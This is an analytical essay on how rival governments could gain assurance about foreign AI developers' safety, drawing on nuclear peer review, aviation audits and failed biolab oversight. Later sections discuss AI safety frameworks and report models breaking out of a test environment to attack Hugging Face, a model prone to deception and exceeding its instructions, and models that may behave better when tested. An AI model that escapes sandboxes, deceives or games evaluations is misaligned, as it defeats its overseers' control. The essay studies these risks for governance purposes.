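After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, nuclear power station operators realised that the worst operator anywhere could discredit all of them. They set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members send experienced staff to review one another's stations. The teams report on strengths and areas for improvement, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. Since the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO has moved towards reviewing each station every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also gives each station a confidential score comparing its safety with the rest of the industry worldwide (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018).

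Foreign governments see almost none of this. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that even a company planning its first nuclear station can't read the review results until it joins. Ding defended this sort of secrecy in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research. He said that a poorly performing station is more willing to submit its data if only its peers will judge it, and that private naming and shaming seems to work better than public shaming in the dangerous industries he has studied. If he is right, secrecy makes stations safer but leaves foreign governments unable to tell which ones have improved. They can easily learn only that an operator belongs to WANO, which is weak evidence of safety because careless operators belong too.

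A station that does badly mostly faces pressure from its peers. Decker and Rauhut consider WANO's audits less compelling than those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American body founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Good ratings from the Institute bring incentives. WANO's *Peer review a potent catalyst for change* gives an encouraging example. Managers at a Japanese station spent more time watching how staff worked, checked their own performance and took advice from outside reviewers, and WANO then noted significant improvements. But WANO chose this example itself, nobody knows how the station would have done without a review, and the company that ran Fukushima was also a member.

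The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own teams of experts to nuclear stations when a government invites them. Their findings are easier to see than WANO's because governments can release the mission reports, and the agency keeps a database of released results going back to 1991, which it shares on request with people in the nuclear industry. A bad finding carries no penalty. In a mission report that appeared among official Dutch documents, the IAEA explains that its visit is not a regulatory inspection and that acting on its recommendations is "entirely discretionary".

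The agency also makes follow-up visits to check what a station has done about the findings. The IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018* includes the results of these visits, but notes that findings varied considerably in scope and significance. A station could therefore fix most of the items on its list and still leave the most dangerous one unfixed.

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, governments review one another mainly on paper. Each member must report every three years on the safety of its civil nuclear power stations, according to the British nuclear regulator, ONR (2026). Other members send written questions, and then groups of countries discuss the reports in Vienna. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records 5,481 written questions before the April 2026 meeting, of which only 79 received no answer. This questioning is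 probably the most informative part of the process, because a government that polishes its own report still can't choose what foreign specialists will ask about it. It is certainly better evidence than the Chinese government's statement in a white paper that China "has done a good job in ensuring its own nuclear safety".

The rest of the process is more lenient. The country under review writes the report, sometimes with help from its industry. For instance, the American nuclear regulator (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations jointly wrote *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). The country under review also belongs to the group that reviews it, and the group adopts its findings by consensus. In 2026 the groups listed 164 "challenges" and 57 "suggestions", which treaty members are supposed to address in their next reports. Some countries noticed that the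 groups' methods and results differed. The treaty's organisers will publish each report 90 days after the meeting unless the country that wrote it objects.

Some members also don't take part as they promised. Thirteen of the 98 sent no report in 2026, and 11 more sent theirs late, including China, which is building as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined. Most of the 13 have no nuclear stations, so their absence hardly matters for safety, but it suggests that a country risks little by not taking part.

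The treaty's members disagreed about who should report on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022. Russia tried to report on it. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) called any report by a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant "not credible". Ukraine, which Britain and the IAEA recognise as responsible for the plant, has no effective control over it. Expert review can't settle this kind of dispute because reviewers first need to know whose work they are judging.

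### Aviation audits with consequences

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well its member states supervise their airlines, airports and maintenance companies, and publishes the scores. Decker and Rauhut point out that these audits are regular and compulsory, unlike international nuclear safety reviews.

The United States runs a separate check that can cost a country money. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with American airlines. According to Airways, a country's airlines can add flights to the United States if its authority meets international standards (Category 1), but can only keep their existing services if it doesn't (Category 2). The rating applies to the authority, so even a well-run airline is restricted if its government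 supervises badly.

The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Argus calculated from traffic data that the main Mexican airlines' share of the US-Mexico market fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023. US airlines could keep expanding and took some of that business. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, called the downgrade a major blow to the Mexican companies and noted that Mexico overhauled its civil aviation law while regaining its rating.

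The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times to help fix the problems and restored the top rating on 14 September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). ch-aviation's *Mexico regains FAA Category 1, touts new US routes* reports that the Mexican government then expected around 50 new routes in the short term.

Mexico had strong reasons to change, and it did. But these figures don't show that flying became safer, and some of the lost market share may have had other causes, since the downgrade came while airlines were recovering from the pandemic. The downgrade also involved a conflict of interest, because American airlines gained from an American regulator's decision. Mexico put up with this because its airlines needed the American market. If Washington rated the Chinese authorities that supervise AI developers, Beijing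 would probably see a bad rating as a trade restriction.

Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation* notes that the FAA never gave details of what Mexico had done wrong, so the public learned little beyond the country's safety category. WANO's reviewers do roughly the opposite, writing detailed reports and keeping them private. For AI, publishing only a verdict could work better than publishing a full report or nothing, since Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that countries accept inspection more easily when it reveals only whether they comply. But the inspectors would still see everything, so a rival would have to trust them.

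In aviation, rivals have come to believe in each other's competence. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that the FAA held China up as a model when trying to help India improve its aviation safety. American officials evidently didn't need China to become a democracy before trusting its aviation record. Ding began his project because China's safety record in aviation and nuclear power had surprised him. China often leads the world on safety measures in these two industries, although many people expect an authoritarian country that is industrialising quickly to hide its faults and have more accidents.

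### How well the comparison fits AI

The FAA could judge China's airlines partly because everyone agrees on what an air accident is. Investigators can count crashes and compare them with the number of flights. Nuclear engineers likewise know they must prevent a reactor core from melting and radioactive material from escaping. The American one-point safety standard for nuclear weapons is even more exact, allowing no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT. AI developers have no comparable figure for the chance that a model will escape their control, and no accepted way to calculate one.

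Ding told Schmidt Sciences that nobody had a concrete scenario of an AI accident. Incidents since then have made the danger easier to picture. But without an agreed definition of an incident, an inspector visiting a foreign developer would first have to argue about what to look for.

Nuclear power and aviation also change slowly. A nuclear power station may run for 40 years or more, so a safety review is still reasonably up to date when the next one comes four years later. An AI developer can replace its best model several times in a year, so much of its safety record concerns systems no longer in use. A good record is therefore weaker evidence for an AI developer than for an airline.

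Another difference is that AI developers compete for the same customers, while nuclear stations in different countries seldom do. A nuclear operator therefore loses little by showing a foreign colleague how it trains its staff, but an AI developer that hosts a visitor from a rival company might help that rival win customers. Ding suspects that industry associations work well when one company's accident damages everyone's reputation. A serious AI accident could have that effect if it frightened the public away from every model, but the other developers might instead gain the customers of the one that failed.

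AI shares the features that made cooperation on nuclear weapons difficult. Its safety knowledge is mixed up with military and commercial secrets, and much of it is tacit. Ding also sees the fear of losing control as common to reactors, aircraft, chemical plants and AI.

Ding's theory also suggests how to pass on particular AI safety measures. Some are simple enough to share as ideas, as the early locks were. A developer can describe how it decides who may shut down a model, and a foreign company can copy that without giving outsiders access to its systems. A system for monitoring a powerful model is more like a modern permissive action link, because engineers have to fit it to the developer's own software and a foreign supplier could hide a backdoor in it. Publishing the design for the other side to build would avoid that risk, but the copy might not work without help from the original engineers.

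## Why did high-containment laboratories fail to convince foreign governments?

An accident in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens can kill people in countries that had no say in how the laboratory worked. Foreign inspectors regularly check nuclear power stations and aviation authorities, but rarely these laboratories. When covid-19 appeared in a Chinese city that had several such laboratories, China had little evidence of safe practice that a suspicious government would accept.

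### Biosafety levels and who checks them

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and describe the precautions a laboratory takes. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 2 is for those that cause moderate disease. Domestic Preparedness explains that level-3 laboratories generally handle agents that can spread through the air and kill, using air-tight enclosures. Level 4 is for high-risk agents with no available vaccine or treatment, and workers there also wear full-body suits with an outside air supply and shower before leaving.

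Outsiders can learn from a laboratory's biosafety level which equipment and procedures it should have, but not how well its staff use them. Two level-4 laboratories can hold the same certificate and have very different accident records.

National authorities do nearly all the checking of high-containment laboratories. No country has to report its level-4 laboratories internationally, according to RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025). A voluntary international standard for managing laboratory risks has existed since 2019, but RAND notes that none of the dozens of laboratories in one global survey had signed up to it. National oversight can also have gaps. In 2007, American government auditors found that no single federal agency was responsible for tracking the country's level-3 and level-4 laboratories.

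Smallpox is the exception. Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) regularly visit the two laboratories allowed to keep the virus, one American and one Russian, and WHO publishes their reports. Both countries need other governments to keep letting them hold the virus, which gives them a reason to accept this scrutiny.

The number of high-containment laboratories is growing faster than oversight of them. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) counted 69 level-4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned, 10 more than two years earlier. About three-quarters of those already operating are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven* reports that the researchers also scored 27 countries on how they manage laboratory risks, and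 only seven earned an overall "good".

### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments exchange some information about their laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, though the treaty's purpose is to ban germ and toxin weapons, not to ensure laboratory safety. It has been in force since 1975, and in 1986 its members agreed to send one another annual declarations to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the declarations now cover research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons and defence research, and vaccine factories.

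The treaty has 189 members, but the most declarations submitted in a single year is 113, so even then about 40% of members sent nothing. The support unit that collects the declarations has only a handful of staff and no power to inspect. Shearer, Potter and colleagues write in *BWC confidence-building measures* that there are doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and that hardly anyone analyses them. The public can read a declaration only if the country that sent it agrees, according to the unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page.

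On the declaration forms, governments state where a high-containment laboratory is, who pays for it, how big it is and what it works on. The forms don't cover accidents, near misses, inspection findings or staff training. An infection that escaped from a laboratory would appear in the declarations only if it caused an unusual outbreak and the government reported the cause honestly. A country could therefore declare a laboratory accurately every year while the laboratory's staff ignored basic safety rules. The declarations address the fear that a rival is making weapons, but they are almost no help to a government worried about carelessness.

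### French help with the Wuhan laboratory

China decided to build a level-4 laboratory during the SARS epidemic of 2003 and asked France for help. French defence officials objected because they feared the Chinese army would use the technology, according to Laske and Massey in *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*. The two governments signed an agreement in 2004 meant to address such worries. China promised to bring its rules on handling pathogens closer to French ones and to keep an inventory of virus strains, and a joint committee was to evaluate the research. When French civil servants asked what would happen if China didn't comply, their managers admitted they had nothing to threaten it with.

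French companies designed the Wuhan Institute of Virology's high-containment laboratory and handled its containment system. Nine Chinese researchers each trained for three weeks at the Lyon laboratory on which it was modelled. The Chinese authorities alone certified the finished laboratory, and the French prime minister opened it in February 2017. About 50 French scientists were meant to take part in research there, but none ever took up a post.

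Hervé Raoul, who ran the Lyon laboratory, visited Wuhan several times and thought the building seemed rather well designed, but he never saw it in operation. He had also agreed to join a scientific council at the institute, but to his knowledge the council never met. France therefore knew very little about how people worked in the building, although it knew a great deal about the building itself.

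American visitors learned more about the staff by talking to them. In *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*, a note for the American health department from about October 2017, Chen recorded a technician's remark that they had to learn everything "from zero", and concluded that they needed help with training. But a few months later, China Daily's *Top-level biosafety lab begins work* reported that the laboratory had passed an assessment organised by China's national health commission, and quoted a description of its biosafety system as "world-leading".

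### The embassy cables of 2018

On 19 January 2018, diplomats at the U.S. Embassy in Beijing sent Washington a cable, *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), about the new laboratory. They reported "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators needed to safely operate" it. They presented this shortage and unclear Chinese rules mainly as limits on how much research the institute could do. For instance, the institute had permission to study Ebola, but the government wouldn't let it import the virus. They added that a Texas university was reportedly training technicians and that more foreign help would be welcome.

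The diplomats also described the institute's bat research with some admiration. Its scientists had found that SARS-like bat viruses could attach to a receptor on human cells, which suggested the viruses could infect people. The diplomats concluded that scientists should keep watching these viruses. The partly redacted text that the State Department later released mentions no accident or broken rule at the laboratory. In a second cable, from April 2018, a French official said that French experts had given the laboratory biosafety training and would continue to do so (CNN, 2020).

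The public first heard of the cables on 14 April 2020, from the Washington Post column *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (Rogin, 2020). Rogin called them "two official warnings" about inadequate safety and wrote that the first also warned that the institute's work on bat coronaviruses risked a new SARS-like pandemic. The released text does not contain that warning and attributes the danger to the bat viruses themselves. According to Pekingnology's *Josh Rogin's WashPo column & book misrepresents a U.S. diplomatic cable*, Rogin later said the warning was in the blacked-out passages, which the State Department has not confirmed.

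Pekingnology's writer works for China's state news agency but writes the newsletter in a personal capacity. He argues that the diplomats mentioned the staff shortage only to explain low productivity. He overcorrects, because they did write that the missing staff were needed to operate the laboratory safely. David Feith, a former State Department official, shrugged when he first heard of the cables but later told Congress that they were "prescient" (Feith 2023).

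The cables are weak evidence about the origin of covid-19. They concern the new level-4 laboratory, but the institute studied coronaviruses in a level-3 laboratory next to it. Nearly any country's first level-4 laboratory would be short of experienced staff when it opened, so the shortage is little evidence that the institute was careless. The first cable was more useful as an early warning about competence, because it identified a weakness that more training could fix. According to Rogin, the US government provided no extra help.

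### The dispute over records and access

The Chinese government restricted information about the coronavirus almost from the start. On 6 January 2020, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a Chinese scientist who had sequenced the virus, according to an Associated Press investigation that ABC News published as *Toxic*. In April, an American official asked to work directly with the Wuhan laboratories (Firstpost, *U.S. official urges China to allow direct work with Wuhan labs*). Clarke and Lam (2021) recount in *Coronavirus Research in China* that, as accusations grew, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that the United States should open up one of its own biological laboratories.

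An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021. Staff at the institute assured the team that they followed proper procedures, but the team did not inspect the laboratories' safety arrangements. WHO later asked the Chinese government for staff health records, safety audit results, any records of safety breaches, and interviews with staff. China refused and proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries instead. This account comes from WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an advisory group of outside scientists.

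Yuan Zhiming, who ran the institute's level-4 laboratory, said in July 2021 that it had never had a leak or a human infection since it began operating in 2018, ThePrint reported. Even if this is true, his denial doesn't cover the level-3 laboratory where the institute studied coronaviruses.

Some American officials worried that they had "demanded access that we ourselves would never provide", according to an email quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *State Department cables*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of the Wuhan institute, so it had little reason to publicise a remark that partly excuses China's refusal.

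China's refusal is weaker evidence of a laboratory accident than it looks. A government hiding an accident would refuse, but so might one that didn't know what had happened or that expected its accusers to use any fault they found against it. American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that Chinese officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak and were hindering the investigation partly because they were unsure where it would lead.

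### Current positions on the origin of covid-19

WHO's advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available scientific evidence supports a natural origin, in which the virus passed to people from bats, directly or through another animal. It could not say when, where or how this happened, and nobody has found such an animal. The group could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it needed. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO (2025)). Most of the group's members restated their conclusions in Nature's *COVID's origins*.

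The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, and the administration renewed the claim in July 2026 (Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026)). American intelligence agencies have been less certain. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards a natural origin, the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory accident, and the CIA was undecided. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory accident, with low confidence.

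The Chinese government said in an April 2025 white paper that its part of the search for the origin of COVID-19 was finished, and suggested that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad. WHO's advisory group has found no evidence for this. Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly judged in 2020 that a laboratory accident was 80% to 95% likely, but the German government told WHO that its report was still in preparation. France's National Academy of Medicine considered both a natural origin and a laboratory accident and reached no firm conclusion.

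The origin of the virus remains unknown. If it came from an animal, the Wuhan institute may have been safe and still failed to convince anyone. If it came from a laboratory, foreign governments had no warning they could have distinguished from the ordinary troubles of a new institute.

### Accidents in Sverdlovsk, Beijing and the United States

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Émigré newspapers and American intelligence raised suspicions within a year. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, and some American scientists found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Tissue that local pathologists had secretly kept showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. A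 team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The Soviet Union could not have admitted the accident without exposing a weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty it had helped to write.

In the spring of 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. Seven other people also fell ill, and the mother of one of the researchers died. Health authorities put close to 1,000 people under quarantine or observation. The outbreak was discovered when a nurse who had cared for one of the researchers became ill. Chinese investigators concluded that staff had taken virus out of the high-containment laboratory, mistakenly believing they had killed it. The head of China's disease control agency resigned.

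Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made much the same mistake with anthrax in June 2014. They sent bacteria they thought were dead to laboratories with weaker protection. By the agency's first count, about 75 staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. The scientists noticed the mistake only because someone had left the culture plates in an incubator for longer than usual and bacteria had grown on them.

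The next month the CDC disclosed that one of its influenza laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a poultry laboratory. Researchers there had discovered the error in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear of it for more than six weeks. Also in July, government staff clearing out a cold room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. WHO's inspectors had been visiting the official American smallpox laboratory for years and had no way of knowing about the vials.

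Inspectors found none of these accidents, which came to light through a sick nurse, some old culture plates, a customer's complaint and a clear-out. The American cases show that money, experience and a free press don't guarantee good practice, though they probably help explain why the public heard about the accidents within weeks rather than 13 years later.

### Why assurance failed

Laboratories had no common measure of safety performance comparable to aviation's accident rates. Nobody publishes the number of infections per thousand hours of biosafety level 3 work. Governments could point to a biosafety level, a certificate or a well-made building, but a careless institute could have all of these too.

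Governments also had no duty to tell one another about laboratory accidents. A government that reported its accidents would have looked worse than one that reported none, and foreigners could not tell whether a country with no reported accidents had safe laboratories or simply did not report them.

The inspectors usually answered to the government that owned the laboratory. Chinese authorities certified the Wuhan laboratory, and the CDC, which helped oversee other American laboratories, had lapses in its own. A rival government that doesn't trust the country won't trust its inspectors either, however good they are.

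Military secrecy also made outside inspection harder. Research on defending against biological weapons often uses the same organisms and equipment as research on making them. The US government has alleged that the Wuhan Institute of Virology did secret animal experiments for the Chinese military, which the institute's leading coronavirus scientist denies. Inspectors looking for safety faults could have uncovered any such work, but refusing to admit them made the allegation more believable, even if it is false.

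Finally, foreign governments asked for most of the evidence after the pandemic had begun, when every document could help assign blame for millions of deaths. The institute's health records would have drawn little attention if it had shared them routinely in 2018, but if it released them today, many people would suspect that someone had altered them.

One could reasonably object that these cases are an unfair test, because nobody had seriously tried to provide assurance. France built a laboratory and then lost contact with it, and the treaty declarations were never meant to cover accidents. Where governments were more open, the results were better. After a student in Singapore caught SARS in a laboratory in August 2003, the government brought in foreign experts and published their report within weeks. The laboratory's level-3 area had no deep freezer, so staff had been storing its viruses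 in a level-2 area, which was embarrassing but easy to fix.

But governments did try twice to arrange international inspections for the related problem of biological weapons. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, largely over access to military laboratories. From 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The laboratory record is therefore fairly good evidence that rivals will struggle to agree on assurance measures, though it does little to show that good measures would fail to persuade them.

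### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but RAND criticised it for neglecting laboratory safety. That same month President Trump ordered an end to American funding for dangerous research on pathogens in China and other countries whose oversight his administration considers inadequate. The order may prevent some risky experiments, but it also discourages the kind of scientific contact through which American officials learned about the staff shortage in Wuhan.

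In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The treaty's reform talks have been slow. CBW Events (2025) reports long-standing disagreement over voluntary openness, which some members see as a useful trial and others as a distraction from binding verification. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) could not adopt its programme of work that December. Neither Trump's pledge nor the talks give foreign inspectors a right to enter a high-containment laboratory.

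The two sides also haven't agreed on what safe practice is. In 2025, Wuhan scientists published research on a bat coronavirus that can infect human cells. They had done the work in a level-2 laboratory with some extra protection, and their institute's safety committee had approved this. WHO's advisory group responded that countries should consider putting such viruses in a higher risk class.

### Which causes apply to AI developers

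AI developers share most of these problems. They have no common measure of safety performance or agreed definition of an incident, and they often choose the outsiders who test their models. Weapons secrecy may be a bigger obstacle for them than for laboratories, because the same model can write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks.

AI developers have one advantage over virology institutes because they sell their models. A foreign official can test a released model through an ordinary account, whereas a virology institute has no product that outsiders could examine for signs of careless work. Such testing doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, which may be its most dangerous ones.

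Foreign governments can also still ask AI developers for safety records without accusing them of anything, because no AI accident has yet killed millions of people. A developer could agree now on which logs it will keep and who will hold a sealed copy. After a serious accident, the foreign government could then check the developer's account against records made before anyone had a motive to falsify them.

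## What do safety frameworks, evaluation reports and staffing figures prove?

Most leading American developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards, which any foreign government can read. An official reading them might want proof that the developer has safety rules, that its staff followed them, and that the rules were good enough to prevent an accident. A published framework proves only that the rules exist. It is much weaker evidence that staff followed them, and it can't show that they would work.

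### OpenAI's rule on hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each danger, it sets a High threshold and a more serious Critical threshold. The cybersecurity rules are the most useful to examine in detail because an OpenAI model reached the Critical threshold in 2026.

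A model counts as Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also counts if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned about malicious customers, but also that a model with such skills could break into the company's own systems.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset score levels to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, can then ask for slower work, such as trials by outside experts. To approximate what a determined attacker could do with the model, the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses requests and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better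 way to use it.

A model rated High needs strong protections against misuse before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Leaders can also relax the safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. They would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. They would also have to announce the change and keep their safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

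A foreign official who mainly fears a runaway model will find less in the framework. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, without thresholds of their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets three tiers for loss of control but calls most of them "exploratory". A model reaches the top tier when monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control, so OpenAI would have to recognise a danger that its own monitors might miss.

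### A Chinese framework for comparison

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework in 2025. The laboratory then applied it to a range of models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). That report covers seven dangers:

- hacking
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
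- AI research by AI systems that escapes human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each danger, the researchers consider where people would use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities the harm would require. They then sort models into three zones. Green models are fit for routine release, yellow models need stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and developers should suspend development or release of red models. The researchers found no model in the red zone in July 2025. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) issued an updated version under the same title in February.

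The two frameworks have much in common, including graded thresholds and a point at which work should stop. The Chinese one is better suited to a reader who fears loss of control, because it measures deception and self-replication directly. But OpenAI's framework applies to OpenAI's own models and names the people who decide, while the Shanghai framework is a method that any developer may adopt, and the laboratory can't stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the laboratory as requiring tests of extreme dangers before release, but this requirement binds only developers that accept it. The Shanghai framework therefore gives an American official good evidence that Chinese researchers know what sensible rules look like, but weak evidence about how China's strongest companies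 behave.

Chinese AI companies have published less. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The Chinese signatories were Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025, none of them Chinese.

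All twelve companies included some form of accountability and a plan for updating the framework, but only eight said when they would halt development. A promise to update a framework from time to time is very hard to break. A stated condition for halting is better evidence because outsiders can later ask whether the developer kept to it.

### Checking a system card

Some of the results in a system card are easy to reproduce. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, includes scores on public tests such as SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. Anyone with an account and enough money can rerun that test and should get a similar score. A foreign official could also send the model dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. If the results matched those in the card, the official would know that Anthropic had reported the most easily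 checked results honestly.

The tests of dangerous abilities are harder to repeat, because developers often run them on a version of the model that lacks its usual refusals and isn't sold. They may also keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. METR records that Anthropic tested an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for biological weapons risks using LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology questions, and trials that measured how much the model helped novices. An outsider could rerun LAB-Bench, but repeating the trials would take volunteers, biologists to grade their work and probably Anthropic's cooperation.

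Some of the most important conclusions are judgements. The policy then in force required Anthropic to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded that it could not, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Admitting this subjectivity makes Anthropic more believable, since a company that only wanted to look competent could have left it out. A foreign expert could criticise the reasoning, but would need to see how Anthropic's researchers use the model to reach an independent view.

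Readers also have to take the developer's word for what happened during training, how well it protects the model from theft, and what the model did inside the company. Even an accurate test result may mislead if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual.

Chinese developers have an advantage here because many of their best models are open-weight. A foreign laboratory can download such a model, strip out its refusals and test it for dangerous abilities without asking anyone. But the laboratory still won't learn whether the developer tested the model before releasing it. An American official might also consider the release careless, since the developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

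### Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the framework's Critical level. In the summer of 2026, some of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was at the Critical level for hacking. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work and slowed the model down.

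Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security for the company's research systems and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, but that only selected testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

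Parts of this record are reassuring. OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof, and accepted a delay and a large computing bill. But an outsider can't tell whether it obeyed its own rule to halt. The rule allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is good enough. Only 25 days passed between its first warning and its announcement that Astra was Critical and on the way to release. OpenAI may have worked very fast or accepted weak safeguards. The framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so a reviewer with those records could probably settle the question.

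OpenAI's written rules also lagged behind its practice. In August, it was rewriting its framework while already dealing with the kind of model the framework was meant to prepare it for. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

That same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The cancellation is better evidence of competence than anything in the framework, because giving up a product is expensive and a developer with poor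 tests would not have found the problem. But it also shows that OpenAI had trained a model that was in some ways less aligned than its predecessors. Jackson gives the company credit but thinks no private company should be making this decision.

### Changing a rule to stay within it

Anthropic has kept a public log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted to four lapses:

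- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without first updating the policy.
- It left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- It did not design the tests in one area to give the safety margin that the policy required.

These are small faults, and Anthropic found them itself, which suggests that somebody was checking. It then loosened several of the rules, for instance extending the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

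A later change looks less innocent. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level of ability. It may have been right, but a foreign reader who looked only at the current policy would see a company in full compliance and would not know that it had made the rule easier to meet just before the release. Readers can find this out because Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy and marks most of the changes. Publishing such a record takes little effort, yet it would embarrass a company that kept weakening its rules for convenience.

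### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

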